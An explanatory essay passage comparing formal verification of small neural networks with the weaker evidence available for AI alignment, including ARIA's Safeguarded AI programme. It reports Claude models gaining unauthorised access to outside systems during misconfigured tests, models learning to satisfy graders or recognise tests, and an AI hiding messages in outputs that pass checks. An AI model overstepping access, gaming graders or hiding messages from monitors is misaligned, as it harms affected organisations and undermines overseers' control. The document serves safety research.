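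Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose two tests each miss a dangerous model half the time. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss it a quarter of the time. But if both fail whenever the model recognises a test, both will miss it half the time, so the second test adds nothing. Anthropic lists this problem among the report's limitations and acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

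In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

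This gives an engineer much less assurance than a proof of the turn rule does. If METR is right, the main reason for confidence will also weaken as models become more capable, whereas the basis for an ACAS Xu proof will not.

Alignment researchers can also search for failures that have already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. It missed the fourth because it left out some transcripts that also involved internet access.

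Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. It was very thorough by the standards of testing, but it depended on one Claude model recognising misbehaviour by another. It covered only what the models had already done, whereas the turn rule's proof also covers flight states that have never occurred.

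### What happens after a failure

When a verifier finds a counterexample to the turn rule, engineers can correct the rule or retrain the network with the counterexample, as Seshia and colleagues recommend. A new proof would then show that the network follows the rule throughout the region, including on inputs not used in retraining. If the verifier runs out of time, engineers can split the region, try another tool or rely on a monitor.

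Retraining is riskier when a model seeks reward. Suppose a developer catches the model breaking promises and penalises it. The model may become honest, or it may learn that graders check for honesty in this kind of test. Either would improve its score on the test that exposed the problem. Højmark and colleagues think this training may leave the underlying tendency in place, because a model that predicts the grader correctly is not penalised.

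Some researchers therefore look inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's measurements of Claude Opus 4.8, whose internal activity showed signs that it was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes. These signs appeared even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Developers can treat such signs as a warning, but they can't yet tell from them what the model would do without a grader.

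After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced an internal analysis, plans for an independent review with METR and changes to the company's practices. It attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This procedure resembles an aviation accident investigation more than an engineer's response to a failed proof.

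### Do proofs about small networks miss the danger?

Someone worried about advanced AI could object that verification succeeds only on networks that don't pose the danger. An ACAS Xu network can't recognise a test or break a promise. The open model that Højmark and colleagues used has about 120 billion parameters, roughly nine million times as many. Faster verifiers wouldn't remove the objection, because someone would still have to define formally what it means for a model to be helpful.

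The objection is right about reward-seeking, but that is not the only danger. Aircraft can collide whether or not anyone builds a more general AI, and an error in a small network can kill people. Amodei and colleagues themselves thought studying practical problems was more productive than studying extreme scenarios.

A better reply follows from the advice to specify the whole system. Engineers may be able to prove limits on what a language model can reach, even though nobody can yet prove that it has good aims. The tests in the four incidents at Anthropic were supposed to have no internet access, which is an easy limit to state. Russell and colleagues had already suggested building "containers" for AI systems that might misbehave. This reply is weaker when a model needs the internet to do its job, because the requirement then has to separate harmful uses from legitimate ones.

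### Is the evidence for alignment too weak?

The opposite complaint is that alignment researchers offer little that an engineer would accept as assurance. Some of the harshest criticism comes from within the field. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that the science of losing control of AI is "to put it generously, nascent". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra adds that most companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove.

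A proof about the turn rule gives a firm answer to a narrow question. The experiments on o3 address a harder question, which no proof can yet answer, and their results are uncertain. That difficulty is a fair defence of the researchers, but it doesn't make the models any safer. A better defence is how they ran the experiments. Højmark and colleagues stated in advance what reward-seeking would look like, tried their method on models with known aims, and reported where it failed. Other researchers can repeat that work on open models and dispute the result.

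Cotra wants far more evidence of this kind, and for outside investigators to publish as much of it as possible so that readers can judge it. Practice in 2026 was far from that, as METR's review of Anthropic shows. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the text, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms for future reviews.

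## Can formal guarantees be extended to advanced AI?

Some researchers propose treating an advanced AI system as untrusted and requiring a proof about its output before anyone acts on it. Two papers from 2023 and 2024 explain how this might work, and a British government programme is trying to build the tools.

### An AI that has to supply a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) rely on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but is easy to check. A complete checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python, and it works the same way whoever wrote the proof. People could therefore let an AI they distrust write a program, as long as it also writes a proof that the program meets their specification. George Necula proposed such "proof-carrying code" in 1998.

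Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the idea to machines. Chips would run only code that comes with a proof, and drones or DNA synthesisers would check each action against formal rules before taking it. If someone tampered with a chip, it would erase its cryptographic keys. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful systems people deploy will not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI tools would then rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code.

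"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that advanced AI can be controlled only through mathematical proofs of safety. The argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, the argument goes, a safety property without a proof must have some way to fail, and a powerful AI may find it. This is right in principle for a mathematical description of one computer. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2408 possible states, so a system may be safe and the proof of its safety still be far too long for anyone to find.

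### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a broader family of approaches. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Sanjit Seshia, Stuart Russell, Christian Szegedy and Clark Barrett, who co-developed Reluplex.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe system as having three parts besides the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the outputs meet the specification, according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

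The world model is the main addition to ordinary network verification. It is needed because a rule against injuring people concerns the effects of a network's outputs, whereas the ACAS Xu properties only relate inputs to outputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
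| World model (0–5) | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

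They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. Reluplex's proofs would reach level 9, but its specifications would reach only level 3.

A guarantee gets weaker the longer it has to last. Suppose the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. A policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

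(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 0.001, this is 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI for limited periods. They would also add a backup system, as in the Simplex architecture, and a monitor that checks for signs that the model is wrong. The formula helps only if someone can justify a value for ε, which is difficult for situations that have never occurred.

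### A DNA synthesiser

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxic substances and accept those that benefit health. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The machine makes a sequence only after the verifier establishes that its risk of harm is below a cautious limit, which doesn't require anyone to understand the AI that designed the sequence.

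Most of the difficulty is in the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that an earlier version of this proposal would have required about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Another critic, Andrew Dickson, argued that nobody could predict how dangerous a virus is without simulating an entire human body.

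Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, answered both critics in early 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann argues that the verifier doesn't have to predict an illness, because a virus that cannot enter a cell cannot infect anyone. The verifier could compare every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether each pair would let the virus in. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 cell-surface proteins, there would be 30,000 pairs, each involving only a tiny patch of cell membrane.

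This check is deliberately too strict, and Ammann accepts that it would also reject some useful gene therapies. But it doesn't cover toxins, and it assumes that anything a group of proteins can do together, a single protein can do alone. Ammann also says the full plan is too hard for current technology.

Omohundro replied to Hatfield-Dodds with a much simpler design, in which a biosafety board approves a list of sequences and the machine refuses everything else. The verifier then only has to compare strings of letters, and engineers have to prove that nobody can bypass the comparison. That looks feasible, but it proves only that a sequence is on the list, and the board still has to judge whether the sequence is safe.

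Omohundro says he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic judge of which DNA is safe for people. But their 2023 paper describes software that would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans", so the critics' reading was reasonable. The list also suits routine orders better than research, which often needs a sequence nobody has made before.

### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection to the framework as a whole. Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, so the framework shifts the problem without solving it. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers asked directly what could go wrong and why. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified that the onboard software would run as designed but had no proof that the craft would land.

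Ammann replies that a world model can be inexact as long as it errs on the safe side. The thermostat proof worked this way, since it never predicted the exact temperature. This is a good answer to the complaint that models are never exact, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a model that reliably errs on the safe side for a complicated system. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation that used three extra springs to model the bat's soft rubber. The robot can beat most people, but as Ammann notes, nobody has a certified limit on the simulation's error.

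Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because the AI needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan it might try. They argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets other people see and dispute those assumptions.

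Hatfield-Dodds also complained that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for formal verification. Ammann mostly agrees, but says the framework checks an AI's outputs against the world model and doesn't need proofs about its weights. This works best when the output is something definite, such as a plan for running a power grid. Ammann doesn't expect the framework to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify.

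An AI could also hide a message in an output that passes every check. If 1,000 plans all meet the specification, its choice among them can convey about 10 bits of information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys one bit. But few practical problems have exactly one acceptable solution, and a reader pointed out that the AI could still signal through its response time.

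Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded, and complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI when asked why it matters. This seems fair, since a verified power grid would limit the damage a hostile AI could do without making the AI itself any safer. Hatfield-Dodds also thought that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. This objection is less fair, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and the monitor checks whether that model still fits the world.

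The two sides did find something they could test. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) lists possible projects, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. The requirement is easy to state, but the proof has to account for how real metal behaves. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would try to build the lock, or that it would fail in design, in manufacture or against a lock-picker. Hatfield-Dodds had earlier declined to co-author the 2024 framework, while still supporting the research as one approach among several.

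### What the impossibility theorems assume

Other critics argue that such guarantees are mathematically impossible. Their theorems have conditions, and the proposals above don't always meet them.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. The paper considers three rules: a program must never perform a forbidden action ("open the safe"), its output must never depend on a secret, and it must always answer eventually. Even the first rule is hard to check. For example, a program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. This program obeys the rule only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

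More generally, no gatekeeper that requires checkable evidence can approve every safe program and reject every unsafe one. Such a gatekeeper could be used to determine which programs run forever, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem showed that no method can do this for all programs. Watching a program run would eventually reveal any violation of the first rule, but not every violation of the other two.

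The theorem applies if programs can run without a time limit and the gatekeeper must approve all the safe ones. Engineers can drop either condition. With a time limit, the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the time is up. No method that is always right can be much faster in the worst case, because a program could compute the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then do the opposite.

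Engineers can also have the gatekeeper reject any program that comes without a proof, even if the program is safe. Proof-carrying code works this way, and Pérez-Acle lists it among the methods that remain possible. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, though some safe and useful programs would never run.

Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million short random programs to see how often the problem arises in practice. About 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught every violation. This is reassuring about accidents but less so about a hostile AI, which could write a program that first becomes unsafe at step 129.

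Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws the stronger conclusion that no AI can be both fully general and permanently certifiable as safe. The argument assumes an AI that can run any computation and rewrite itself, and a verifier that must give the right answer about every such system. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed, finite system can still be checked in principle, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. An AI that changes itself could stop after each change and wait for a new proof, although this would be slow and some safe changes would never be proved safe.

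One of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems is about verifiers that check a limited number of a system's behaviours. A system can always behave well in those cases and badly in others, which is a weakness of testing. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that every verifier that finishes must work this way, but the proof about the fan network is a counterexample, because it covered every permitted temperature without sampling any.

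A third group of results concerns how much computation verification requires. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites the proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, though verifiers still solve most of the competition's problems. It also cites a newer proof that verifying even simple properties of one kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The transformer result is a much more serious obstacle to verifying a language model directly, but it doesn't affect a gatekeeper that checks only the model's outputs.

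### Safeguarded AI

ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has put £59 million into trying the approach. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, first author on the guaranteed safe AI paper.

The first thesis, ARIA's term for a programme's founding argument, set the technical aim of showing that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Showing this would also serve a political aim by helping to build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through gatekeepers. One part of the programme would develop tools for writing world models and proofs, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results to physical systems such as energy grids.

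In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine learning part of the programme shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple said in the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than expected, and that companies would probably soon produce the skills the programme had planned to pay for. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen.

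ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original plan assumed the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, and that events disproved this. A gatekeeper cannot protect anyone from an AI that other people run without one. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

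In *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society harder to attack, mainly by using AI to produce verified software. The £18 million went to the tools. Ammann cites DARPA's HACMS programme as evidence that verified software can withstand skilled attackers. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

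By mid-2026, ARIA had allocated all the money for tools but only part of the money for applications. A call for proposals that closed on 1 July invited teams to build and verify security-critical components or to test them by attacking them. Earlier application projects were continuing, including one on drug supply chains, whose team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how supplies move. The programme ends in late 2027.

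Moving the £18 million makes sense if AI companies were going to develop the same skills anyway. The second change was a bigger loss, because the cancelled projects would have tested the original idea most directly, by having an AI control a physical system under a guarantee. Ammann still hopes to return to such systems once the tools are better.

### Code that comes with a proof

Tegmark calls the new way of working "vericoding" in a talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*. A person writes a formal specification, and an AI writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it. A small, trusted checker then accepts or rejects the proof.

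A proof checker checks only whether a program has been proved to meet its specification, so it cannot detect that a requirement is missing. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and an AI could prove that it does. Requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input would rule out this program, but one that met both requirements could still take a year to run or send a copy of the list to a stranger.

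ARIA expects this kind of checking to be harder for an AI to game than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. For example, a program can't pass by memorising the test answers.

The method is appealing because it saves human effort. Tegmark and Omohundro call the work of producing seL4, the verified operating system core used in HACMS, "gargantuan". AI systems now write code much faster than people can review it. With machine-checked proofs, reviewers could concentrate on the specification and its assumptions. Ammann wants tools that help by pointing out hidden assumptions and cases reviewers may have overlooked. ARIA is also developing a database where many AI systems can work on proofs at once. It would accept a theorem only with a valid proof.

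A verified program can be safe to use even if the AI that wrote it has bad aims, as long as the specification covers everything that matters. But the proof applies only to the program, not to what the AI will do with its next task or with any tool it can use without supplying a proof. An untrustworthy AI that helps write the specification could also leave something out on purpose.

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of AI-written, verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for making AI itself safe. Ordinary code won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using unverified models. Restricting AI to being a tool doesn't help much either, because a user can ask the tool which action to take and have a robot carry it out.

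Ammann partly agrees. The new thesis lists as an open question how well alignment methods will work on more capable models, because how much AI can help the programme depends on how reliable it is. The programme therefore still depends partly on alignment research.

### Proofs from understanding a network

A few researchers still try to prove properties of the AI itself. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues studied small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. They used interpretability, the study of how a network produces its answers, to shorten proofs about the transformers' performance.

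Suppose the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63. The most obvious proof is to run the network on all 64^4 lists, about 17 million, and count the correct answers. This gives the network's exact accuracy, but each extra number in the list makes the proof 64 times as long.

Suppose researchers find that the network gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. They could check the 4,096 possible pairs of numbers to see how much more weight the network gives the larger one, then calculate how much the rest of the list could interfere. This proof is much shorter, but it gives only a lower limit on accuracy. The limit is close to the true figure if the explanation is good, but may be useless if the explanation is poor.

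Gross and colleagues compared proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding of the network. More understanding made shorter proofs possible, and the tightness of the proven bound indicated how faithful an explanation was to the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method mainly as a way to grade explanations, and cites two later papers that use it, one from 2024 and one from 2025.

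The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern anyone could explain. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.0, and four unexplained effects can each shift the result by up to 0.3. In practice they would often partly cancel out, but a proof has to cover the case where all four shift the result the wrong way, for a total of 1.2, so it fails even if the network is always right. In a larger network, many more such errors could add up.

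The transformers had a single layer and lacked parts that ordinary language models have. Even for these networks, Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof about how the network copies a number to its output by much. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates that hold in typical cases. Such estimates might work for larger networks, but they would protect less against someone deliberately looking for an exception.
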